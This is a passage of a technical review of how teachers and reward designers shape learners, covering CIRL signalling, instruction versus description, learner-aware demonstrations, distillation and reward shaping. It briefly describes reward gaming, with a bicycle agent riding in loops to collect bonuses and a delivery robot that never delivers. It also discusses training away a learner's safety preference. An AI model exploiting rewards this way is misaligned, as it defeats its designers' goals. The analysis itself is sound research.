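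The same calculation shows when she should do this. Two staples lead to a total of 92(1 − θ), and one of each leads to 51, so one of each is better when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and, by symmetry, 51/92 (about 0.554). A robot that knows she is teaching will take one of each to mean that θ is somewhere in that range, rather than exactly 0.5. The average of the range is still 0.5, so the robot still makes 50 of each, and neither side has a reason to change.

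The proof shows that literal demonstrations can be worse, but not that they are much worse. In this game, the human changes her behaviour for only about 11% of the possible values of θ. Teaching raises the average total across all values of θ from 69.0 to about 69.3.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a more consistent benefit in a navigation task. A simulated human first steered a robot around a grid, and then the robot had to collect as much reward as it could on its own from a random starting place. The reward depended on how close the robot was to each of 3 or 10 known points. The robot learned with a standard IRL method that models people as acting well but imperfectly. The "expert" human went straight to the place with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that place was. The "instructive" human gave up some reward to produce a path whose features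 matched the average the robot's model predicted for someone with her reward function. In the illustrated case, that path visited both high-reward areas.

They tested both kinds of human on the same 500 random reward functions. The instructive human led to lower regret, and the robot's estimate was closer to the true reward function and predicted behaviour more accurately. All of these differences were highly significant (F > 962, p < .0001). The advantage in estimate quality was larger with 3 features than with 10, while the advantage in regret did not vary with the number of features.

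Regret also depended on how noisy the robot assumed the human to be, and was lowest when it assumed moderate noise. A robot that assumes random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that assumes perfect behaviour can't distinguish between the many reward functions that share a best path. If the robot assumes a little noise, the human can show it which of those reward functions is right.

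### Waiting as a signal

The office game is small enough to solve by hand. In larger games, a planner has to choose the robot's actions together with a rule that specifies what the human would do under each possible reward function. With three possible actions and six possible reward functions, there are 3⁶ = 729 such rules to consider at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) shows that the planner can find the best solution by searching only over the robot's actions. Because the human already knows the reward function, the planner can calculate her best action directly once it fixes how the robot will respond to each of her actions.

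The test was a game in which a human and a robot cook together and only the human knows the recipe. With two ingredients and three possible recipes, the old method took 394.5 seconds to solve the game and the new one took 0.11. With four recipes the old method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. The new method also works with humans who make mistakes, as long as they are still more likely to choose better actions and it is known how much more likely.

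Malik and colleagues could solve larger games, which let them study what good teaching involves. In one game, the human wants either a sandwich (one meat and two bread) or a soup (one meat, one bread and two tomatoes), and the robot starts with the meat. If she wants soup, she adds a tomato, which only the soup contains. If she wants a sandwich, she waits a turn, because adding bread would be useful but would also fit the soup. The robot knows she would have added a tomato for soup, so it infers from her waiting that she wants a sandwich.

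In games with three ingredients, this pair always made the right dish. When the human acted as if alone and the robot used IRL, they failed up to half the time. In another test, with four recipes, Malik and colleagues paired humans with robots trained to expect either a perfect human or an error-prone one. When the human taught, pairs made the right dish more than 90% of the time, even if she made mistakes. When she didn't teach, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was otherwise rational and about 40% if she made mistakes.

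All of these humans were simulations programmed to play the game. Malik and colleagues' only test with real people was a pilot study, which they call "very preliminary". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already warned that the best pair of strategies assumes someone can program both players. A real cook might stand still to think, and a robot that took this as a request for a sandwich would do worse than one that ignored the pause.

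### Telling a learner what to do, or what is good

If a robot understands language, a person can tell it that she wants a sandwich instead of standing still to signal it, but she has to decide what to say. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compares two kinds of message. An *instruction* names an action, such as "take the spotted red mushroom". A *description* gives a fact about the reward function, such as "blue mushrooms are worth −2".

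Their learner is a tourist picking mushrooms. There are nine kinds, which vary in colour and pattern, and each patch contains three of them. The guide can see the tourist's present patch but not the ones that will come later, and can send only one message. Her best message depends on the *horizon*, *H*, which is the number of patches in which the tourist will have to choose:

$$U = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}} + \left(1-\frac{1}{H}\right)U_{\text{future}}.$$

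Here $U_{\text{present}}$ is the reward the tourist can expect in the present patch after hearing the message, and $U_{\text{future}}$ is the average of that expected reward over all possible patches. If the tourist visits only one patch, an instruction is ideal, because the guide can name the best mushroom there. But a given kind of mushroom turns up in only a third of patches, and a tourist who takes the instruction literally will choose at random in the rest. A fact about blue mushrooms helps in the roughly three quarters of patches where some mushrooms are blue and others aren't.

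In simulations, instructions worked better for a single patch and descriptions for longer trips. The best description also depended on the guide's horizon. In one example, a guide with a medium horizon warned against blue mushrooms. With a long horizon, she described green ones, which made no difference to the present patch but mattered most for the rest of the trip. Even for a single patch, descriptions did nearly as well as instructions, because one fact is often enough to identify the best of three mushrooms. Instructions had a clearer advantage when a patch held more mushrooms.

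A learner can also use the guide's choice of message as evidence of what she was thinking. Sumers and colleagues build on a theory of language with the same structure as the equations of Shafto and colleagues. When Alice says she ate some of the cookies, Bob concludes that she didn't eat all of them, because she would have said so if she had. Similarly, a tourist who hears an instruction can guess that the guide was thinking mainly about this patch and avoid reading too much into it. If the tourist hears a description instead, he can guess that she was thinking further ahead.

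In a test of this, 99 people acted as guides and sent 2,772 messages for trips of one, two or four patches. They mostly gave instructions for one-patch trips and descriptions for longer ones. Several artificial learners then interpreted the messages. The table shows each learner's average expected reward in a random patch after one message, and the regret it built up over 25 further choices while also learning from its own experience.

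| Learner | Reward per patch | Regret over 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Gets no message | – | 12.14 |
| Takes messages literally | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assumes the guide planned for one patch | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assumes the guide planned for four patches | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Knows the real length of the trip | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Infers the guide's horizon from the message | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Most of the benefit came from getting a message at all, which reduced regret by 1.91 even for the literal learner. Reasoning about the guide's intentions reduced it by up to 0.81 more. The learner that inferred the horizon earned slightly more per patch than the one that knew the length of the trip, apparently because people didn't always plan for the whole trip. Both learners that assumed a fixed horizon did worse than the one that inferred it.

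Unlike the theory's ideal guide, the guides regularly chose a true description when an available exaggeration would have earned the tourist more. The theory's formula rewards only good choices by the tourist, so a guide who followed it would sometimes say that spotted mushrooms are worth 2 when they are worth 1. This is the same trick as reporting 20 for B. The guides chose which message to send to suit the learner, but did not distort its content. Sumers and colleagues point out that a learner could draw even stronger conclusions if it knew it could rely on this truthfulness.

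### Treating every signal as a message

John Wentworth's essay *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* (2020) proposes applying this kind of reasoning to everything people tell an AI. When someone says "I want X", a computer normally takes X as its goal. Wentworth wants it to infer what the person chose those words to convey.

In the essay's example, Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, and Bob has to work out which. She can send one of three messages, "My object is round", "My object is red" or "This is not a pipe". Taken literally, "round" means the circle, "red" leaves the circle and the triangle equally likely, and "This is not a pipe" rules out nothing. But if Alice had the circle she would have said "round", so "red" must mean the triangle. The circle and the triangle now each have a better message than "This is not a pipe", so that one must mean the square.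 Bob is certain after one round, whereas the robot in the garden only approached certainty, because Wentworth assumes that Alice always sends the best message.

The proposal extends beyond language to an AI's own source code, which the AI could treat as a message from its programmers and try to infer what they meant to write. If its code and its model of people were accurate enough at the start, it might correct the remaining errors itself. Wentworth calls the range of starting points from which this would work a "basin of convergence", and suggests measuring its size in simple models to learn which errors matter most.

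Wentworth also says that the idea solves "basically none of the core problems of alignment". Bob's reasoning works only if Alice reasons the same way. Many other codes would work equally well if both knew which one they were using. As players of the word game Codenames know, people don't reliably think through several layers of what their words imply. The AI would therefore need a good model of how people actually choose their words, and some way of representing human values in the first place.

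A commenter on the essay called the proposal "basically CIRL" with a human smart enough to communicate in this way. On this view, the hard part is still making sure that the model of the human leads to the right conclusions about what she wants. Another comment mentioned research in which a learner that took people literally was more robust than one that assumed they were teaching.

Wentworth replied that the proposal differs from earlier ones because the AI could revise all of its assumptions, including the ones about communication. But if it started outside the basin, it would have no fixed assumptions to fall back on. The proposal seems able to improve a nearly correct system, but not to show whether a system is nearly correct. A badly wrong model of the programmers would also produce confident conclusions about what they meant.

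Hao, Jhaveri and Shafto (2023), in *Common Ground in Cooperative Communication*, point out that earlier models of cooperative communication all assumed that the two sides share their knowledge perfectly and completely. In the garden, the woman and the robot have to agree on which rules are possible, how likely each one is and which examples she could have shown. If she has a third rule in mind, such as watering whatever looks dry, the robot will misinterpret the rose however carefully it reasons.

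### Do language models infer a teacher's intent?

Large language models are trained on a great deal of human communication, so they may have learned some of this reasoning without being given the equations. The clearest evidence concerns models as teachers. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave models a map of points worth different rewards and the route a learner had taken through it. The learner knew only some of the connections between points and had chosen the best route it knew. The model could reveal one more connection. To choose well, it had to infer from the route which connections the learner didn't know. A simpler strategy was to reveal whichever connection joined the most valuable points.

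Most models' choices best fitted the formula for an ideal teacher who infers the learner's knowledge from its route. Most also scored close to that ideal, whereas human teachers split into high-scoring and low-scoring groups. The researchers then tried a prompt that helps people. It asked the models, before choosing a connection to reveal, to mark three that the learner probably didn't know. The models marked sensible connections, but doing so didn't reliably improve their teaching and sometimes made it worse. The models tested included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

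There is less evidence about models as learners. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) proposes a framework in which a learner infers an instructor's stance and incentives from what the instructor chose to show. The framework was better than the alternatives at telling deliberate teaching from material that someone merely came across, and it correlated with human judgments at r = 0.958. But the models were working within a purpose-built framework, and the baseline methods got worse on real teaching material, so the result is limited evidence of what a model infers when nobody asks it to.

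Models may also be too trusting. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) asked people and models about the motives of a whistleblower. The models rated duty and concern for others higher than people did, and self-interest and intent to harm lower. The signal for bad motives inside the models was also weak, so they weren't detecting malice and leaving it out of their ratings. A whistleblower isn't a teacher, but a learner with the same bias would tend to assume that its teacher means well, which pedagogical inference already assumes.

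Even a model that infers intentions well would not automatically use that ability during training. It can infer why a user phrased a request in a certain way because it reads the request, but an annotator's comparison reaches it only through the reward model. The Bradley–Terry formula does not represent the annotator's reason for choosing, so if she preferred the worse answer to teach the model something, the reward model would learn to score that answer higher.

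## Demonstrations for a learner with its own preferences and limits

The learners so far went wrong only by misreading the teacher, and did what she wanted once they knew what it was. Other learners may understand a demonstration and still be unable or unwilling to copy it. In *Learner-aware Teaching*, Tschiatschek and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that prefers motorways because they are safer, while its teacher demonstrates the most fuel-efficient route. In another example, a robot shows a vegetarian how to cook roast chicken. To teach such a learner, the teacher has to know what it will do instead of copying the demonstration.

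### The nearest acceptable behaviour

Tschiatschek and colleagues study a learner that moves around a grid and collects objects. Stars are worth 1.0 and pluses 0.9. Objects reappear as soon as the learner collects them, so the best behaviour is to walk to the nearest star and stay there. But some cells contain green markers, and this learner accepts at most a 10% chance of being within one cell of a marker.

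The learner works out how many stars and how many pluses a demonstration collects on average, counting later ones slightly less, and looks for a behaviour with the same totals rather than copying each move. These totals are the demonstration's *feature expectations*. A behaviour that matches them has the same true value as the demonstration, because the true value is a weighted sum of the totals.

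Every behaviour is then a point on a graph, with stars along the horizontal axis and pluses along the vertical one. The possible behaviours fill a shape without dents, because the learner can mix any two of them by tossing a coin. The learner's preference rules out part of this shape. If the demonstration lies in the part that remains, the learner matches it exactly. Otherwise, it chooses the nearest point in that part.

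The nearest point can be very bad. Suppose the learner has time to collect ten objects, and both stars are next to green markers, so at most one of the ten can be a star. The teacher demonstrates collecting ten stars and no pluses.

| Behaviour | Stars | Pluses | True value | Distance from the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 10 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Nearest acceptable | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
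| Best acceptable | 1 | 9 | 9.1 | 12.7 |

The learner collects one star and then nothing. It could have collected nine pluses as well, but the teacher collected none, so each plus would take it further from her example.

If the teacher instead demonstrates one star and nine pluses, the learner copies her and earns 9.1. This is altered feedback, since she would never behave that way if she were acting for herself. A learner that didn't mind green markers would lose 0.9 by copying her.

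### What the teacher gains

The gain in this example is 8.1, or 9.1 minus 1.0. The theorem on the value of learner-aware teaching in *Learner-aware Teaching* gives the general form:

$$\max_{\pi:\ \mu(\pi)\in\Omega_L}\langle w^*,\mu(\pi)\rangle\;-\;\big\langle w^*,\ \mathrm{Proj}_{\Omega_L}(\mu(\pi^*))\big\rangle\;\ge\;0.$$

Here $\mu(\pi)$ stands for the feature expectations of a behaviour $\pi$, and $w^*$ for the true weights, 1.0 and 0.9. Their product is the behaviour's true value. $\Omega_L$ is the set of feature expectations that the learner accepts, so the term before the minus sign is the value of the best acceptable behaviour. The best behaviour of all is $\pi^*$, and Proj maps its feature expectations to the nearest point in $\Omega_L$. The term after the minus sign is therefore the value of what the learner does when the teacher ignores its preferences. The difference can't be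 negative, because the maximum is taken over all of $\Omega_L$, including that nearest point. It is zero if the learner can copy $\pi^*$.

The theorem assumes that the teacher knows $\Omega_L$ and can convey feature expectations exactly. A reviewer of *Learner-aware Teaching* complained that the results sounded trivial, because a teacher with less information should obviously do worse. That is a fair point about which teacher does worse, but the theorem doesn't determine how much worse.

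To measure the size, Tschiatschek and colleagues used a learner that treats its preferences as costs instead of strict limits. It maximizes

$$H(\pi)\;-\;C_r\cdot\text{mismatch with the demonstration}\;-\;C_c\cdot\text{violation of its preferences},$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the randomness of its behaviour. This term stops the learner from committing itself to more than the demonstration supports. In the main experiment $C_r$ was 5 and $C_c$ was 10, so the learner cared more about its preferences than about copying.

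Each ten-by-ten grid held two stars, two pluses and two dots worth 0.2 each. Green markers were on or next to the stars, and yellow markers were one or two cells from the pluses. Learner L1 had no preferences. L2 avoided cells within one step of a green marker. L3 extended this to two steps and also avoided cells with yellow markers. L4 kept more than one step away from yellow markers, and L5 more than two. Collecting an object ended the run with a probability of 0.1, so no behaviour could score much above 9. The table shows average scores over ten random grids.

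| Teacher | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores preferences | 7.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Accounts for preferences | 8.00 | 7.20 | 4.86 | 3.15 | 1.30 |

L2's single preference, to avoid stars, made the ordinary demonstrations useless to it. The teacher collected only stars, so L2 learned nothing about pluses. With a teacher who accounted for this preference, L2 scored 7.20, exactly nine tenths of L1's 8.00, as one would expect if it collected pluses instead of stars.

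Another reviewer asked why the scores in the second row fall, and whether the method fails for learners with many preferences. Much of the fall would probably happen with any teacher, because L5 avoids the surroundings of both stars and both pluses and is left mainly with dots. Some of it may come from the search for a good demonstration, which can get stuck on a mediocre one, and Tschiatschek and colleagues ran the search from only two starting points. We can't tell from the scores how much each cause contributes.

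### Finding the limits by watching

A teacher who doesn't know the learner's preferences and can't observe the learner can generally do no better than ignore those preferences. Tschiatschek and colleagues therefore let the teacher work in rounds. She gives a demonstration, sees the feature expectations of the learner's resulting behavior, and uses them to choose the next demonstration. They propose two methods for this, both for learners with strict limits.

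The *volume search* keeps track of everything the learner might still accept. In the example, the teacher starts by demonstrating ten stars, and the learner responds with one star and no pluses. She draws a line through that response, at right angles to the direction of her demonstration, and crosses out everything beyond it, which here means everything with more than one star. The learner can't accept any behaviour there, because if it could, it would have mixed that behaviour with its present one to get closer to her demonstration. The best remaining point is one star and nine pluses, so she demonstrates that, and the learner copies it in the second round.

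The search stops when the learner comes within a small distance ε of the demonstration. The map always includes everything the learner really accepts, so the last demonstration is at least as good as the best acceptable behaviour. The learner's score is therefore at most ε below that of the best acceptable behaviour. If the learner's limits consist of *m* linear inequalities and there are *d* reward features, the number of rounds grows no faster than $m^d$.

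In the *line search*, which needs no map, the teacher starts from what the learner does now and demonstrates something better, going as far as she can in the direction that raises the true value fastest. After the learner settles on one star, the teacher might demonstrate 5.7 stars and 4.3 pluses. The learner still accepts only one star, but it matches the pluses, and its score rises from 1.0 to 4.8. The next two rounds raise it to 6.9 and then 7.9.

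The guarantee for this method is that the score rises in every round and eventually comes within 2ε of the best acceptable behaviour. It holds only if the teacher can always find a demonstration at least a fixed distance α ahead of the learner, until the learner's score is within ε of the best. The number of rounds is then of the order of

$$\frac{D^2}{\varepsilon\,\alpha}\,\log\frac{D}{\varepsilon},$$

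where *D* is the width of the whole map.

In tests with L2, both methods soon came close to a teacher who had known the limits from the start. The volume search did slightly worse in later rounds. The simulated learner only approximated the nearest point, so the teacher sometimes placed her lines slightly wrong. The line search kept improving, perhaps because it uses only the learner's latest behaviour and so doesn't accumulate errors in a map.

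Both methods assume that the teacher sees the learner's feature expectations exactly. In *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (2023), the teacher instead sees only a little of the learner's behaviour and doesn't know how the learner updates its beliefs. In each round, the teacher picks a situation, watches how the learner acts in it, infers the learner's current policy, and then chooses a demonstration.

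Watching one learner may not help a teacher teach the next. In *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, Lopes and Melo (2019) studied a teacher with a group of different learners. They found conditions under which one demonstration works for everybody, but as the learners grow more different, there may be no such demonstration. The number reported for B had the same problem once one learner cut it to a third.

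### Features the learner cannot perceive

Some learners would copy the teacher but can't perceive enough to do so. In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) consider a learner that perceives fewer features than the teacher. Their example is a row of five cells worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner must move left or right at every step and can perceive only whether a cell is the middle one.

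The best behaviour is to go right and then alternate between the last two cells. To the learner, this looks the same as going left and alternating between the first two, because both behaviours leave the middle cell quickly and never return. If the learner picks the wrong one, it does as badly as possible. The teacher can reduce this risk by alternating between the middle cell and the one to its right. The learner may still alternate between the middle cell and the one to its left, but it then does less badly.

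| Demonstration | Average value per step if the learner guesses right | If it guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The two cells on the right | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| The middle cell and the one to its right | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The second demonstration is better only in the worst case. If the learner is equally likely to choose either side, both demonstrations have an average value of zero. No demonstration can give this learner information it cannot perceive.

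Haug and colleagues measure the problem by the *teaching risk*:

$$\rho=\max_{v:\ Av=0,\ \|v\|\le 1}\langle w^*,v\rangle.$$

The matrix *A* turns the true features into the ones the learner perceives, so $Av=0$ means the learner can't detect the change *v*. With the true weights scaled to length 1, ρ is the largest difference in true value that an undetectable change of length 1 can make. It ranges from 0, when the learner perceives everything that affects true value, to 1, when it perceives nothing that does. If the learner matches everything it can perceive in a demonstration, its true value differs from the teacher's by at most ρ times the distance between their full feature expectations.

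In the row of cells, ρ is 1 because the middle cell is worth nothing. Haug and colleagues propose giving the learner new features, for instance by installing a sensor in a robot or telling a person what to look out for. At each step, their algorithm adds the available feature that lowers the risk most. Here, ρ would fall only to 0.95 if the learner could recognise the fourth cell, but to 0.77 if it could recognise the fifth.

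A risk of 0.77, though still high, would be enough in this case, because a learner that can tell how often the teacher visits the fifth cell can match her only by going right. Haug and colleagues also found the bound too pessimistic in their experiments, where learners often did well at fairly high risk.

They tested the algorithm on grids with 100 features, 70 of which the teacher could add. It did much better than adding features at random, and almost as well as simulating the learner with each candidate feature before choosing one. The simulations took far longer and required the teacher to know the learning algorithm, while their method requires her to know only the true weights and which features the learner perceives. If she isn't sure which features the learner perceives, she can consider several possibilities at once. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019), a simulated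 teacher keeps one model of a learner with all the features and one for each feature that might be missing, and at first treats the complete model as ten times as likely as any other.

### Teachers that learn to be easy to copy

All of these results depend on a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. A third reviewer of *Learner-aware Teaching* gave this as a reason for not scoring the paper higher, and added that a small grid is very different from cars, kitchens and surgery. Later work on robots doesn't use linear rewards. The teacher is usually another program, which learns a task in simulation with information that the robot won't have, such as the exact position of every obstacle. The robot then has to copy that program using only a camera.

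In *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024) train a teacher and student together and penalize the teacher for being in situations where the student can't predict its actions. In one test, a maze had a safe path through lava, but only the teacher could tell the path from the lava. An ordinary teacher took the path, and its students failed to follow. The penalized teacher walked around the maze, and its students reached the goal in every test run. The penalty and a related training step also raised a drone's success rate at avoiding obstacles from 38% to 46%, and a robot arm's at opening a drawer from 61% to 88%. The drone's teacher learned to point the camera in the direction of flight, and the arm's teacher learned to keep the drawer handle in view.

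A penalty forces a compromise between doing the task well and being easy to copy. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, instead restrict the teacher to information that the student also has. They train one network to encode the teacher's observations and another to encode the student's, so that two observations of the same moment produce nearly the same code. The teacher learns to act on the code alone, so the student can use the teacher's policy directly. The table shows the student's success rate on three tasks.

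| Training | Finding a hidden corner | Crossing a field of obstacles | Collecting objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying an ordinary teacher | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Copying a penalized teacher | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Restricted teacher | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| No teacher | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

In the first task, the ordinary teacher knows which of four corners is the goal and goes straight there. Its student doesn't know, so it can only guess, and it was right about a quarter of the time. The restricted teacher doesn't know the corner either, so it has to learn to search, which its student can copy. A badly fitted teacher can be worse than none, since students without a teacher beat those that copied an ordinary or a penalized one. Mammadov and colleagues don't prove that the student will always be able to copy the restricted teacher, and they tested only simulated learners.

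### Demonstrations for small language models

Language models have different limits. Developers often train a small model on worked solutions written by a larger one, which the small model may not be able to use. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten models on either long or short solutions to the same mathematics problems. The five models with 3 billion parameters or fewer all did better with short solutions, and the five larger ones all did better with long solutions. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 34.2 after training on short solutions and 27.0 after long ones, while one with 32 billion scored 59.3 after short solutions and 73.0 after long ones.

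These comparisons leave out how the models did before training. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, added that baseline and found that most of the models had become worse, so the original experiment had mainly compared how much harm the training did. They then chose tasks on which the large models were far ahead and training usually helped. The smallest students sometimes still learned more from the weaker teacher, but when one teacher was much better than the other, students trained on its solutions did as well or better.

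A teacher model's strength alone is a poor guide to how well its students will learn, though. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) paired 11 teacher models with 5 students. The smallest student scored 29.6 after learning from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and 34.2 after learning from an 8-billion-parameter model that was worse at solving the problems. The most useful solutions contained words that the student gave a low probability but still ranked near the top of its possible next words. The student learned little from solutions made up of likely words, or from words it ranked far down. A score based on this pattern correlated at 0.86 with the students' results. A developer could use the score to choose among correct solutions, which would be selected feedback, and nobody would have to demonstrate anything second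 best.

### Accommodating a preference or removing it

Learner L5 scored 1.30 with a teacher that worked around its preferences. Tschiatschek and colleagues varied the two weights and found that L5 would have scored far higher if it had put less weight on its preferences.

| Weight on copying | Weight on preferences | L2, ignored | L2, accounted for | L5, ignored | L5, accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
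| 5 | 10 | 0.01 | 7.20 | 0.00 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.17 | 6.90 | 0.00 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 5 | 8.14 | 8.13 | 0.00 | 1.69 |
| 10 | 1 | 8.39 | 8.36 | 8.49 | 8.46 |

L5 scored 8.49 from an ordinary demonstration when its preference was weak. Accommodating a strong preference gains 1.3 points over ignoring it, and weakening it would gain about 8.5, if the teacher could do so. She could then also go back to demonstrating what she thinks best, without working out a new detour for every task.

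But the score measures only what the teacher values, not why the learner avoided the markers, and the learner may have had a good reason. In the self-driving car example, the car prefers motorways for safety, and one reviewer objected that the teacher seemed to be the bad one, urging the car to break rules and endanger people. Training this preference away would save fuel but remove a safeguard. There is no similar reason to keep a learner that halves B.

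The learner's limits can also be physical. Training can't remove these, but a new sensor might. Adding a sensor seems the least troubling of these changes because it lets the learner see more without altering its preferences. The learners in *Learner-aware Teaching* give their preferences fixed weights, which demonstrations can't change. The experiments therefore show how much the teacher would gain if a preference were weaker, but not whether she could weaken it or what else in the learner would change if she did.

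## Rewards that differ from the designer's true values

A teacher sometimes teaches best by demonstrating something she would never do herself. Similarly, a designer who writes a reward function for reinforcement learning can reward exactly what she values, or she can reward something else that gets this particular learner to achieve more of what she values. Turner's essay defended the second option by treating reward as a tool for shaping a neural network. Thirteen years earlier, researchers had stated the choice of such a reward as an optimization problem.

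### The best reward for a limited agent

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated two things that reinforcement learning usually treats as one. A true measure *F* scores everything an agent does in its lifetime, and a reward function *r* gives the agent the numbers it learns from. The *optimal reward problem* is to find the reward function that leads to the highest expected score on the true measure:

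$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}\big[F(h)\big], \qquad \text{where } h \text{ is what agent } A \text{ does when it learns from } r.$$

The expectation is an average over the environments the agent might face. The answer has a subscript *A* because a different agent may need a different reward.

In their first experiment, the agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry except for one step after each meal, and the true measure is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. Drinking scores nothing, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty, and after a drink it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each with one number for every combination of hunger and thirst. This was the best:

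| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses 0.04 more per step if it is also thirsty, although the true measure doesn't include thirst. Every reward function that beat the best one based on hunger alone had a similar penalty for thirst, and only a narrow range of penalties worked. If the reward for not being thirsty was too high, the agent didn't eat often enough.

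The agent used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the future reward from each action in each state. With unlimited time, Q-learning finds the best behaviour for any reward, so the agent would eventually have learned that water is useful. But it had only 75,000 steps, and the thirst penalty helped it learn this sooner. In a second experiment, the food was in boxes and appeared only halfway through the agent's life. The best reward function encouraged the agent to open boxes from the start, so it already knew how to open them when the food appeared.

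Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that a reward that differs from the designer's true values can help only because agents have limits that may keep them from finding the best behaviour. An agent without such limits would always find the behaviour with the highest expected reward. If that reward matched the designer's true values, no other reward could lead to better behaviour.

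To test this, Sorg and colleagues put a simulated bird in a grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. From the worst position, the bird has to plan eight steps ahead to see a worm. A bird that plans only four steps ahead sees no reward from there, so all moves look equally good and it wanders at random. The researchers added a bonus of 1 − 1/*c* for each action, where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that place. Repeating an action after two steps earns 0.5, and repeating it after ten earns 0.9. The bird still can't see a distant worm, but it now searches the corridors systematically until it is close enough to see one.

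The bonus made no difference to a bird that planned eight or more steps ahead, or to one that didn't plan at all and so moved at random whatever its reward. It helped a lot at the planning depths in between, and at some of them it helped at least as much as planning two more steps ahead.

In another version, the bird could plan any number of steps ahead but could see the worm only when they were in the same cell.

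| Agent | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.01 |
| Moves at random | 6.0 |
| Rewarded for eating, plus the bonus | 74.5 |
| Keeps track of where it has already looked | 115.3 |

With the true reward, the bird did far worse than one that moved at random. It planned as if it could see everything that mattered, so it probably got stuck acting on bad predictions. The best reward gave the bonus almost seven times as much weight as eating. This reward made up for much of the bird's poor memory, but a better memory would have helped more.

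Some of these rewards also worked in environments they hadn't been tuned for. Another bird couldn't tell its position inside a dark room, and with the true reward it kept going in and out of the same side. Sorg and colleagues gave it a penalty for being in places where its predictions kept failing and a bonus for actions it had rarely tried. This raised its score from 13.8 to 89.5 worms per 1,000 steps, when the best possible was about 90.3. In a different world, where a fan blew the bird off course, it scored 78.2 with the same reward, 33.5 with the true reward, and 80.6 with a reward tuned for that world. The learner was the same in both worlds.

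Finding these rewards took a lot of computation, because the researchers had to simulate the agent's life with each candidate reward. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) instead proposed adjusting the reward gradually while the agent runs, using the experience it gains.

### Bonuses that cancel out

*Reward shaping* means adding rewards for intermediate steps so that the agent learns faster, but it can easily go wrong. In one early experiment, a program learning to ride a bicycle got a bonus for progress towards its goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly.

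Suppose a robot has to carry a letter from the hall up the stairs to a landing, and from there deliver it to a study. Delivery earns a reward of 5 and ends the run. The robot can also take a lift from the landing back to the hall. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, so a prompt delivery, on the third step, is worth 0.81 × 5 = 4.05.

The designer now adds a bonus of 1 for each step towards the landing, which makes delivery worth 1 + 0.9 + 4.05 = 5.95. But a robot that keeps taking the lift down earns a bonus of 1.9 on the first lap, and each later lap is worth 0.729 times the one before. The laps add up to 1.9 / (1 − 0.729) = 7.01, so the best policy is never to deliver the letter.

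In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell identified a kind of bonus that avoids this. It is easiest to derive without discounting. The bonuses around any loop must add up to zero, so that the robot gains nothing by going in circles. Any two routes from the hall to the landing must then earn the same total, because each forms a loop with the same way back. The designer can therefore give each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its *potential*, which is the total bonus for getting there from the start. The bonus for a single move from *s* to *s′* is the difference, Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*). Potential works like height above sea level, in that a walker who returns to her starting point has climbed as far as she has descended.

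If later rewards count for less by a factor γ per step, the bonus becomes

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a whole run, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only the potential of the starting state $s_0$ is left. If the run ends, the final state must have a potential of zero. The added total is the same for every policy, so the best policy does not change.

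For the robot, let Φ be 0 in the hall, 1 on the stairs, 2 on the landing and 0 after delivery.

| Move | Simple bonus | Potential-based bonus | Discount | Discounted potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to stairs | 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Stairs to landing | 1 | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Landing to hall | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 0.81 | −1.62 |

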